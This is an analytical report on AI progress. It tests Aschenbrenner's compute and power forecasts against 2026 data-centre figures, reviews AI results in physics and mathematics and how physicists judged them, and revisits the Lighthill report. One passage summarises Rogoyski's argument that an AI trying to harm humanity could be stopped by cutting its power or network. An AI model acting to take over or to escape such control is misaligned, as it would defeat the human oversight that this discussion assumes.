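In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in 2022 on a cluster of chips that needed about 10 MW. The computing used in training was growing roughly threefold a year. He extended that trend to forecast a cluster of about 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030. The 100 GW cluster would cost over a trillion dollars and use more than a fifth of the electricity that the United States now generates.

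He thought power would probably be the tightest constraint and proposed using natural gas. He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months. Building enough turbines would be harder, but he thought it feasible for about $100 billion, and wrote that an efficient gas plant takes about two years to build. He called the real barriers in the United States "entirely self-made", meaning slow permits and companies' climate commitments. He also expected memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, to limit the supply of AI chips, but thought both would be fairly easy to expand.

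Aschenbrenner thought it pretty likely that a cluster costing around $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI, and he did not think AGI depended on the 100 GW cluster.

### Hossenfelder and Natelson on building things

Sabine Hossenfelder accepts much more of Aschenbrenner's essay than most sceptics do, and rejects only the intelligence explosion, partly because of energy. In her 2024 piece for Nautilus, she wrote that AI would soon outsmart people, mainly because people are not very smart. She argued that human thinking is slow and full of mistakes, so a machine that just did it faster and without the mistakes would have a dramatic impact. She also thought most people and governments badly underestimated how much power a superintelligence would give its owner, and she expected governments to take control of AGI once they understood this.

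She argued that a typical power plant produces about 1 GW, so a 10 GW cluster by 2028 would need ten such plants as well as the computers. More generally, no industry can grow much faster than its suppliers. A company that wants ten times as many AI chips needs far more memory, transformers and cables, and the firms that make those need more machinery and raw materials. People have to approve plans and move things at every stage, and "everything that needs to be done by people is very slow". She thought it absurd to expect both a 100 GW cluster and a workforce of robots within six years.

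Douglas Natelson, a physicist who studies nanoscale materials, raised similar doubts on his blog, though he said he was no expert on AI. In *Artificial intelligence, extrapolation, and physical constraints*, Natelson (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that any resources exponential growth needed would be available. Finding a site for a gigawatt power plant and building it takes years. The chipmaker TSMC was extremely motivated to open its factories in Arizona, yet the first had already taken three years and the second had probably slipped to 2028.

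Natelson also doubted that AGI was two years away, and he pointed to the brain, which weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 20 watts, whereas AI systems drew tens to hundreds of megawatts. He compared today's methods with Ptolemy's astronomy, which could predict the planets' positions very precisely with enough circles, although Newton's theory did the same far more simply. Perhaps there is a similarly compact way to build AGI that nobody has found.

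An anonymous reader replied under the post that the question is whether current systems are good enough, however inefficient. This is a fair answer, because Colossus 2 can draw as much power as 62 million brains and its owner can pay for it. If Natelson is right that a more compact method exists, that is also a reason to expect faster progress once a person or an AI discovers it.

### The forecast against the figures for 2026

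Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was good. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt, as did the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which reached 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 also has more computing capacity than the million H100s he expected.

His figure for 2028 looks too high. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as the largest project then under way, and it should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.4, but the site would still be far below 10 GW.

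| Year | Aschenbrenner's largest cluster | Largest single site, as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 GW | 1.2 GW, operating |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 2.3 GW, under construction |
| 2030 | 100 GW | 10 GW, proposed |

The last row shows SoftBank's proposed site in Ohio. According to *Planned 10-gigawatt Softbank data center in Ohio might be the largest* in Tom's Hardware, SoftBank plans to install the first gas turbines within a year and the rest by the end of the decade. The site would need about a third as much power as all of Ohio's plants could generate in 2024. If the single-site record keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 10 GW in mid-2029 and 100 GW in early 2032. But Fairwater, at 2.3 GW in 2028, would be well below that trend.

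However, companies do not have to put all their chips in one place. Ostrovsky notes that the largest American power plant generates about 7 GW, and expects AI companies to get round such limits by linking several sites with optical fibre and training one model across them. Aschenbrenner had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), OpenAI's Stargate programme should exceed 9 GW across seven sites by 2029. If these sites count as a single cluster, Aschenbrenner's predicted 10 GW would arrive only about a year late. Counting them this way is generous to him, since OpenAI will use much of the capacity to serve customers.

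His forecast for AI's total electricity use shows the same pattern. He expected it to equal about 5 per cent of American generation in 2026, 20 per cent in 2028 and 100 per cent in 2030. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts the consumption of AI-focused data centres worldwide at 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity and about 3.6 per cent of American generation. The market researcher Gartner forecasts that AI servers will consume 84 per cent more electricity in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Growth at around that rate would make Aschenbrenner's forecast for the year slightly too low.

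For 2030, though, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects only 465 terawatt-hours, which is 11 per cent of American generation rather than 100 per cent. Some critics think the IEA is too conservative. But even if the current American trend continued and the country's AI data centres needed 100 gigawatts in total, as Ostrovsky says they could, they would use only about a fifth of American generation.

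Power also limits AI less than the large figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load, including cooling and other overheads. That is a great deal of electricity for a new industry, but a rich country can supply it, since New York State alone needs about 31 GW at its peak.

### Turbines, memory and neighbours

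Construction is often the quick part of a data centre project. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt data centre can be built in two years or less, and Ostrovsky mentions a 140 MW one that Elon Musk's company xAI brought online in 122 days. Natelson was right that such projects take years, but two years is compatible with a rapid takeoff.

Hossenfelder's point about suppliers has held up better. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of slides from June, shows waits of years for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. The blogger Philipp Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in May, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. He credits Aschenbrenner with seeing early that power would be the main constraint, but reports that the wait for the largest turbines had reached six years, three times as long as Aschenbrenner allowed for building a whole plant.

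Companies can avoid the queue for the grid by generating power on site, but this also takes turbines. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that a site running on its own gas plants has to build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than it needs, in case some of them fail or demand jumps. Data centres could instead draw on the grid when other demand is low. Ostrovsky reports that if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent, by partly shutting down at peak times, American grids could supply them with 76 GW. The engineering is difficult, and so far there are only early proposals.

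Memory makers are the clearest case of suppliers failing to keep up. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers earned 369 per cent more from the main type of computer memory than a year earlier but shipped only about 4 per cent more of it, so buyers paid about four and a half times as much for the same amount. Sharma (2026), in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*, explains that making one bit of the fast memory in AI chips takes as much factory capacity as making three bits of the ordinary kind. The IEA expects the shortage of fast memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

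Aschenbrenner had called memory comparatively easy to expand, so the shortage counts against his view. But high prices eventually lead manufacturers to build new factories, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) already raises the possibility that they will end up with too many. Such a shortage can delay an AI company by a few years, but it seems unlikely to last for decades.

Money has been easier to find. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected this to rise by 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion. Aschenbrenner had forecast around $500 billion of AI investment for 2026. Not all of the companies' spending is on AI, but he clearly did not exaggerate their willingness to spend. The companies can no longer fund everything themselves, however, so construction could slow if investors lose confidence.

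Local opposition can also slow data centre construction. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a Gallup poll from March in which 71 per cent of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Lawsuits and protests have held up the Stratos project in Utah, which would use more electricity than the rest of the state if it grew to its full 9 GW. But Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* notes that other huge projects face fewer obstacles and are on schedule. In November the AIAIAI.FYI map showed 76 large sites in operation, 20 under construction and eight that opponents or courts had contested or stopped. Opposition may affect where companies build more than whether they build, though it has been growing.

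Newer projects also give Natelson some support. In July two companies announced a 1.8 GW campus on the site of a former uranium plant in Kentucky, which already has water and transmission lines. CNA's *NextEra, Brookfield plan $100 billion data center at US uranium site* reports that the campus is due to start operating in 2028 and be completed in 2032. If sites of this size take six years from announcement to completion, a 100 GW cluster could not be finished by 2030.

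### Rogoyski on fragile supply chains

Andrew Rogoyski, who began his career as a physicist and later helped to set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey, thinks the same dependence makes AI easy to stop. In *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, published in Live Science in September 2026, he argues that AI needs power, cooling, specialised chips, networks and technicians, all of them scarce and often fragile. In most scenarios, cutting the power or the network would stop a machine that was trying to kill humanity. He adds that a real superintelligence might realise that destroying the industry it runs on would be self-defeating.

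He considers a "great disappointment" more likely than a catastrophe. Advanced AI could prove too expensive and not useful enough to continue on its present path, unless its costs fall to a fraction of today's.

Supply chains have been under strain. The IEA reports trade restrictions on minerals and batteries that data centres need, and attacks on data centres in war zones. However, in an April assessment included in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Josh You judges that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, could slow the expansion but probably wouldn't derail it. One data centre is easy to interrupt, but interrupting all 99 of the large ones that Epoch AI now tracks would take a coordinated decision, which their owners and customers would have strong reasons to resist.

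The argument about cost is also weaker than it was. According to the IEA, the energy AI needs for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, so the same work costs a fraction of what it did. People then spend the savings on harder work. Generating video, or letting a model reason at length and act on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Customers have been paying for this work, and Ostrovsky puts revenue growth at the fastest-growing AI company at about tenfold a year. The investment could still prove excessive, but it is hard to call AI a disappointment when revenue is growing this fast.

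### Doing more with the same hardware

The best answer to the energy argument is that self-improvement might need little new hardware, because more efficient software lets a company do more with the electricity it already has.

Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that better algorithms were already raising efficiency about threefold a year. He argued that automated researchers could compress a decade of such progress, a gain of 100,000-fold or more, into one year. A much smaller gain would be enough to undermine Hossenfelder's argument. If software became ten times as efficient, Colossus 2 could do the work of a 12 GW site without new turbines. Threefold annual gains would achieve that in about two years, even without an intelligence explosion.

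The power now available could also support a lot of AI labour. Our World in Data cites an IEA estimate that a long request to an AI agent, with reasoning, uses about 50 watt-hours in the chips, or perhaps 125 including cooling and other equipment. At 125 watt-hours each, a one-gigawatt site could handle 8 million such requests an hour. If each did as much as a researcher does in ten minutes, the site would do the work of over a million researchers. Current models can't do research that well without supervision, and a system that could might need much more energy. But unless it needed hundreds of times more, there would be enough electricity to run thousands of copies.

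The difficulty, again, is that experiments need computing power. At the companies for which Epoch AI has figures, the final training run uses less than a quarter of the computing for research and development, and most of the rest goes to experiments and failed attempts. If a million AI researchers shared a fixed number of chips, many would be waiting for results.

AI companies can still find more energy for research. Our World in Data thinks that serving users probably takes more energy than training, so a company could move chips from its customers to its research if it was willing to lose the revenue. The total supply is also growing. OpenAI's computers needed about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Hossenfelder's argument requires energy to be scarce enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, which is not obviously the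 case if a company's supply can triple every year.

Her argument is much stronger against the claim that an explosion would quickly transform the economy. A better algorithm can make a chip do more, but producing more copper takes new mining equipment and people or robots to run it. Even memory-chip makers, whose industry is among the most advanced in the world, could not raise their output by more than a few per cent in a year when prices more than quadrupled. An AI that designed an excellent household robot would need motors, batteries and chips for every one it built, and would have to wait for the factories that make those parts to expand.

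## How physicists judge AI's work in physics and mathematics

Theoretical physicists work mostly with equations, as language models can too, so theirs was one of the first sciences in which experts could watch AI attempt their own jobs. During 2026 the leading models went from struggling with research problems in theoretical physics to solving nearly all of a set of problems that each took specialists about a day. Physicists disagree less about these results than about what remains for people to do and whether success with equations carries over to laboratories or to AI research.

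### The gluon formula

The best-documented case is a formula published in February by Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks together inside protons. To predict what happens when gluons collide, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of a particular outcome. The textbook method is to draw a Feynman diagram for each way the process could happen and add up the contributions. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, *n*, but the contributions often cancel and leave a very short expression.

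Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes how it spins relative to its direction of motion. When two gluons are minus and the rest plus, the amplitude has a famous one-line formula from the 1980s. When only one is minus, textbooks gave an even simpler answer, which was zero, at least for "tree" diagrams, the ones without closed loops. The argument is a matter of counting:

1. The amplitude contains one polarisation vector for each of the *n* gluons. To produce a number, each vector has to pair up with another polarisation vector or with a particle's momentum.
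2. Physicists can choose a reference direction for writing these vectors. One choice puts them all at right angles to each other, so any pair of them gives zero.
3. Every vector therefore needs a momentum, but a tree diagram supplies at most *n* − 2 of them. With five gluons there are five vectors and at most three momenta, so every term vanishes.

The loophole is in step 2. Physicists can split the momentum of a massless particle into two halves, each a pair of numbers. The convenient choice of reference direction involves dividing by a quantity that is zero when the first halves of two gluons' momenta line up, so the argument fails in that case. Guevara and colleagues studied the "half-collinear" arrangement, in which all the first halves line up but the second halves do not. This arrangement can't occur in a real collider, because in ordinary space-time the second halves would line up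 too. It requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a space-time with two time dimensions, both of which theorists use as mathematical tools.

The physicists calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. Apart from some standard factors, the answers contained only signs. Let s(*i*, *j*) be +1 or −1, depending on whether the second half of gluon *j*'s momentum points to one side or the other of gluon *i*'s. For four gluons, the amplitude is

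A₄ = ½ [s(2,3) · s(4,1) + s(1,2) · s(3,4)]

The expression for five gluons had eight terms, and the one for six had 32. The physicists suspected a simpler pattern but couldn't find it. They had tried ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, but "it just fumbled", the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger recalls in the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

GPT-5.2 Pro did better. It simplified the expressions for one special case, in which the minus gluon comes in and all the plus gluons go out. From these it guessed a formula for any number of gluons:

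Aₙ = the product, for *m* from 2 to *n* − 1, of ½ [s(*m*, *m*+1) + s(1, 2+…+*m*)]

Here 2+…+*m* stands for the sum of the second halves for gluons 2 to *m*. Each factor is +1 or −1 if its two signs agree and 0 if they differ, so the whole amplitude is +1, −1 or 0. The formula for six gluons now has four factors instead of 32 terms.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that an internal version of the model then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. After that, the physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Their checks included a standard recursion that builds amplitudes for many gluons from amplitudes for fewer. In March they extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, according to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons*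 (2026). By August other physicists had cited the half-collinear case as an exception to the rule that these amplitudes vanish, in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026).

### How impressive was it?

Alex Lupsasca, who co-wrote the paper and works for OpenAI, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger, who does not work for OpenAI, told the Harvard Gazette that the team might have found the trick the next day or never.

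Matt von Hippel, who did research on amplitudes before he became a science journalist, was less enthusiastic. In *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like*, on his blog 4gravitons, he compared the model's contribution to what an unusually bright student might achieve in a project of several months. He thought most students could have simplified the expressions with ordinary algebra software, perhaps after struggling for a couple of weeks, and that the general formula was easy to guess from there. The proof interested him more, because it began with an old-fashioned technique that none of the human authors was known for using. He thought this would have shown initiative in a student but was less impressive in a model trained on the whole literature. Still, he thought it could be very useful in a field whose specialists seldom read one another's papers.

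He also complained that OpenAI hadn't published the prompts, so outsiders could not tell how much help the model had received. The earlier human contribution is clearer. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) points out that people chose the problem and knew where to look, following a clue in earlier work by Edward Witten and others. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a leading figure in the field, said he had long felt that computers might be able to take over the fiddly work of finding simple formulas.

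Von Hippel's rating seems about right, because people had the surprising idea that the amplitude is not zero. But less than a year before, the same physicists had given an earlier model much the same problem and got nothing useful.

### Problems that nobody had published

The gluon team picked a single problem, and success on one problem may be luck. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, set out to test models more systematically. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Raju first gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected. He and a colleague then asked other physicists for similar unpublished results, each of which would take a top specialist about a day.

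In September, when the problem set was still incomplete, the best models solved about 60 per cent of it. By the time all 50 problems were ready, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 per cent. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 a problem. Some of its answers differed from the official ones because the physicists had made subtle mistakes, which they found when they rechecked their work. Raju does not plan a second edition. He thinks that well-defined calculations people can do are barely a test any more, and that the next step up is open research problems, which have no known answers to mark against.

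Von Hippel wrote in the summer of 2026 that he would start to worry when AI solved one of the big outstanding problems in amplitudes. One example was calculating a six-particle amplitude to nine loops in a simplified relative of the gluon theory. Each extra loop makes the result more precise but greatly increases the work, so he thought these problems would need either a new idea or far more computing power than academics can get. He wanted to know whether AI could get round such a limit, because many frightening scenarios depend on calculations that look impossibly large.

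Staff at Anthropic read the post and gave one of von Hippel's problems to Claude, which solved it for about $1,000. Over 90 per cent of the computing cost was for running the language model, and the rest was for the calculation itself. The known recipe turned out to need less computing power than von Hippel had assumed, so Claude had not overcome any limit. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Von Hippel, whom Anthropic paid to write about the episode, thought it showed a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do, but little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs. He doubted that Claude could have solved the problem six months earlier.

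Many of the physicists who have assessed AI's work have ties to an AI company. Nathaniel Craig, who praised the gluon paper in OpenAI's announcement, later took a visiting position at the company. Raju's test matters partly because he and his contributors designed it themselves and expected the models to do worse than they did.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

AI's work has gone further and faster in mathematics than in physics. On 10 August Anthropic announced in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed, but one of its roughly 600 attempts improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic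 did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof. Scientific American, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can ever break down. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how the company had written out its results in full in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In October OpenAI released hundreds more results. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, just over three months after the failed attempt. The failure of the August technique was a poor guide to what AI would do next, though Scientific American may well have been right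 that the technique itself led nowhere.

On 26 October OpenAI announced the AI result closest to physics, a proof that the equations of Yang–Mills theory define a consistent theory in four dimensions. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework behind the strong and weak nuclear forces, and physicists had used it for decades without such a proof. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. They reported on 10 November that the Lean code, about a million lines long, established the statement they had been asked to check. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page explanation.

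Since then, the dispute has been about the proof's value. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, published on Not Even Wrong, Columbia University mathematical physicist Peter Woit calls OpenAI's presentation extremely misleading. OpenAI had linked the work to a million-dollar prize problem that has two parts. The first is to prove that the theory exists, and the second is to prove that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. The model proved existence in a weak sense, showing that at least one version of the theory exists but not that it is the only one. Woit points out that the official problem description explicitly rules out such a proof as a solution to the first part unless it also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap.

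Witten, who helped to write that description, was kinder and called the existence proof a very important milestone. But he thought it unlikely to change how physicists work, and guessed that a proof of the mass gap was "pretty far off". He noted that the existence proof built on a programme from the 1980s and that the mass gap has no comparable starting point.

### Why a proof does not settle a question in physics

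Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well. A proof would add little to that trust, and it could not have saved the theory if the predictions had been wrong. In Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models argues more generally that a physical theory can be consistent and still not describe our universe, whereas a valid proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like.

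Quantum gravity is the usual example of a problem less suited to AI. Vishnu Jejjala, a theorist at the University of the Witwatersrand, explains in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that the Yang–Mills proof suited AI well because the theory was known, a strategy existed, and a computer could check the answer line by line. In quantum gravity, physicists haven't agreed on what needs proving. His colleague Kevin Goldstein thinks the best theorists will probably be machines within five years, but still considers a theory of quantum gravity highly unlikely in the near future because experiments can't reach the relevant energies.

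Von Hippel's objection is slightly different. He thinks physicists already have candidate theories, each with some unpalatable consequence, and that choosing among them depends more on "which bullets you're willing to bite" than on technical skill. This is a problem for the test Sam Altman put to David Deutsch, in which a future model works out quantum gravity. According to Huxiu, some researchers already say they have developed a new approach to quantum gravity with GPT-6 Astra, but they can't use an experiment or a proof checker to find out whether it is right.

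### Schwartz and Ginsberg on asking good questions

Physicists may still be needed to decide what to calculate, even if AI can do the calculations. Matthew Schwartz, a theorist at Harvard, and Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself, argued about this in March 2026 at the American Physical Society's summit in Denver. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports the exchange.

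Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. He told the audience that the machines were growing about tenfold a year, and that "we are not growing much smarter". He suggested that people may be no more able to understand a theory of everything than cats are to understand chess. He also suggested that with AI's help, a century could produce 10,000 Einsteins instead of one.

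He measured growth by the number of parameters in a model, which is a bad proxy for intelligence. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, so tenfold growth every year would have given the models of 2026 about 175 quadrillion, far more than any company could train. Schwartz's own experience is better evidence. He had recently supervised Claude through the calculations for a paper in quantum field theory, and he wrote on Anthropic's website that it might be the most important paper he had ever written, because of the method and not the physics.

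Ginsberg replied that asking questions is the essence of physics and was still entirely a human ability. He also argued that language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, whereas physicists are at their best when they don't. Raju's test has since weakened this second claim, because Astra was not repeating a consensus when it disagreed with specialists about their own unpublished work and turned out to be right. But the specialists had posed the questions, so the test does not weaken Ginsberg's claim about asking them.

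Schwartz and Ginsberg disagreed less than they seemed to. Schwartz also thinks that choosing problems is the fundamental thing people can do that AI has not mastered, and the panel settled on something like "taste" as the human contribution. Both also said that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade. The enthusiast here was a university professor and the sceptic was a DeepMind employee, so an employer's interests do not explain everything that physicists say about AI.

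### Will AI replace theorists?

Jared Kaplan, a former student of Arkani-Hamed's, helped to develop the modern study of amplitudes before he co-founded Anthropic. In January 2026 he gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists in two or three years, writing papers as good as Witten's with little human help. Wolchover (2026), in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, also quotes his view that ten-year plans for new particle colliders are rather pointless, since AI would be building them by then. By contrast, Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, said that AI was making people worse at physics. She saw chatbots making mistakes and students relying on them too heavily.

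Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, addressed the same prospect in a lecture at the Perimeter Institute in June. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics*, Brown (2026) says language models have gone from preschooler to graduate student and beyond in half a decade, and considers what will become of theoretical physics if that continues. Unlike Kaplan's forecast, his discussion is conditional on the trend continuing.

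Replying to Kaplan in 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, von Hippel accepts for the sake of argument that AI will write papers as good as Witten's within three years, but doubts that theorists would lose their jobs on that schedule. Universities have separate budgets for staff and equipment, rather than a single pot of money to spend on whatever yields the most research. They also want to hire people who can win grants, and an AI can't apply for one. A government that wanted to cut physics could use AI as an excuse today, whether or not the technology was ready. Physicists might also hand most of their work to AI themselves, but he expects this to happen unevenly, with some subfields banning it and others competing to use it.

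He adds that nobody should expect practical uses to confirm a new fundamental theory. Transistors depend on quantum mechanics and satellite navigation on general relativity, but a deeper theory would matter only at energies that people cannot harness, so no device would depend on getting it right.

Von Hippel's argument about jobs is good, but it addresses only one of the two parts of Kaplan's forecast. AI could write excellent papers while every professor kept their job. An AI company that wanted a million automated theorists, or a million automated AI researchers, would not need a university's approval to run them. Slow institutions are therefore a reason to doubt that AI will quickly transform academic science, but a much weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion inside a company.

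Some of those institutions may also change faster than von Hippel expected. According to Huxiu, Raju has stopped taking on doctoral students for now, partly because students used to build their intuition by doing the kind of calculation that AI now does for a few dollars. This is only one professor's decision, but it didn't need a funding body's approval.

### What surveys of physicists can show

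The physicists in these debates chose to speak up, so they may not be typical. The Institute of Physics (IOP), which represents physicists in the UK and Ireland, consulted a wider group for a 2025 report. Its survey in September and October 2024 drew 700 complete responses, 90 per cent of them from IOP members. It then held a one-day workshop for 40 people from universities and industry.

Three-quarters of the respondents thought AI offered benefits for physics, and another 22 per cent thought it might. 69 per cent thought it carried risks, and another 21 per cent thought it might. Two-thirds had used AI, most often to analyse data, but it was central to the jobs of only 16 per cent. Respondents worried about inaccuracy, misuse and irreproducible results. They were not very concerned about losing creativity, but many feared losing understanding. Gross's committee faced roughly this problem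 when it certified a proof it could not fully explain.

The survey defined AI broadly enough to include statistical methods that particle physicists have used for decades, so it was not specifically about language models, let alone AGI. It is also two years old. The workshop's participants voted on the most promising opportunities within the following five years. "Physics-informed AI", which builds physical laws into the software, got 10 per cent of the votes, and "agentic AI", which works through a research problem by itself, got 4 per cent. Agentic AI was solving Raju's problems less than two years later.

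APS News' *How are physicists feeling about AI?* (2026) reports more recent views, but they are anecdotal because they come from interviews with a handful of people at the American Physical Society's March summit. Nearly all the interviewees said they were most surprised by how fast the models were improving. One postdoctoral researcher said that a coding task that used to take four or five hours now took a 10-to-15-minute conversation with a chatbot. Several shared Ginsberg's worry about AI's preference for consensus, and several called themselves cautiously optimistic.

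### From equations to experiments

So far, AI has changed experimental physics less than theory. Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale and is leading work on the American Physical Society's policy statement on AI, told Quanta Magazine in September that the fastest changes in particle physics were in theory, while experimentalists were "still playing". In Quanta's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*, she describes using AI to tune the magnets, target and running times of an experiment at Fermilab, and to recover data from old experiments whose software no longer runs. These uses save a lot of labour, but physicists still have to wait for new data.

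Even in theoretical physics, more papers have not yet meant many more discoveries. Researchers posted about 30 per cent more papers on high-energy theory in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Woit attributes the rise to language models, and wrote on Not Even Wrong that he had not heard of much in these papers that was both new and significant. He did think a later result by Craig and an OpenAI model was more interesting than most. It concerned a mathematical problem connected with the Standard Model of particle physics.

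One difficulty is that people have to check the papers. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a trial in which ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a paper together within hours, which people then took weeks to check. For the gluon formula, the model took 12 hours to produce its proof, and the physicists took a week to check it and write it up. Even an instant proof would have cut the total only from seven and a half days to seven. Lean removes this bottleneck in mathematics, as long as people confirm that the code states the right theorem, but physics has no equivalent for deciding whether an assumption about nature is true.

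AI research falls between the two, so these results are more relevant to an intelligence explosion than to the rest of science. A researcher who wants a model to learn faster can train it and measure the result, much as a physicist can check a gluon formula against a recursion. If Schwartz is right that a problem now takes little more work once it has been clearly specified, AI should soon be able to do a great deal of AI research. The remaining work would be choosing which problems to specify. In Anthropic's test, Claude Mythos seldom made better choices than researchers who thought they had chosen well, but Schwartz and Ginsberg both think AI may catch up within a decade.

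## How earlier predictions turned out

It is too early to check Schwartz's forecast that language models will surpass human intelligence within five years. But the dates of many older forecasts have passed, and both sceptics and believers got some of them wrong. The fairest way to compare the two sides is to check what each expected, by what date, and whether it happened. A claim without a date may still be a good argument, but it deserves little credit as a forecast because there is no point at which we can say it failed.

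### Lighthill's report

James Lighthill, who held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge, was an expert on fluid dynamics. He had no background in AI when the Science Research Council, which funded much of British university science, asked him to assess the field. He finished his survey in July 1972, after two months of reading and correspondence. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that he spent 39 full days on it and charged £12.60 a day.

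The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI research and several replies. Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or inspect factory parts. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, "building robots", was meant to connect the other two, and included programs that solved puzzles or conversed about toy blocks on a table. He thought that A and C had produced some respectable results, though fewer than researchers had hoped for, and that B had largely failed.

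He gave one general reason for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. A program that reasons by trying out combinations of its stored facts has 1,023 combinations to try with ten facts, about a million with 20, and more than 10³⁰ with 100. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about ten more facts. Pinker later made a similar argument about Aaronson's sped-up Einstein.

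Programmers could avoid the combinatorial explosion with heuristics, by which Lighthill meant rules and estimates taken from human experience of a problem. But each set of heuristics worked only in its own narrow area, and he thought that most of the intelligence in such a program came from the programmer. He concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

This was right as a forecast for the twentieth century. AI researchers had written to him that a general intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but neither happened.

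Lighthill did much worse on particular abilities. He wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted, and that the prospects for commercially useful machine translation were poor. Banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques by the late 1990s, and a cheap phone can now take dictation and translate it. These were large errors of judgement, though not failed forecasts, because he set no dates.

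Their common cause is Lighthill's assumption that people would have to put the knowledge into a program by hand. He assumed this because learning seemed feasible only for tiny problems, such as recognising the ten spoken digits. A language model depends on a huge amount of human knowledge, as he thought any successful program would, but it gets that knowledge from text during training.

One of Lighthill's less famous objections has lasted better. In his survey *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973), he argued that problem-solving ability is of little use without the capacity to feel and relate to other people, because there is "no way of seeing which are the right problems". Schwartz and Ginsberg made a similar point in Denver when they settled on "taste" as the human contribution to physics.

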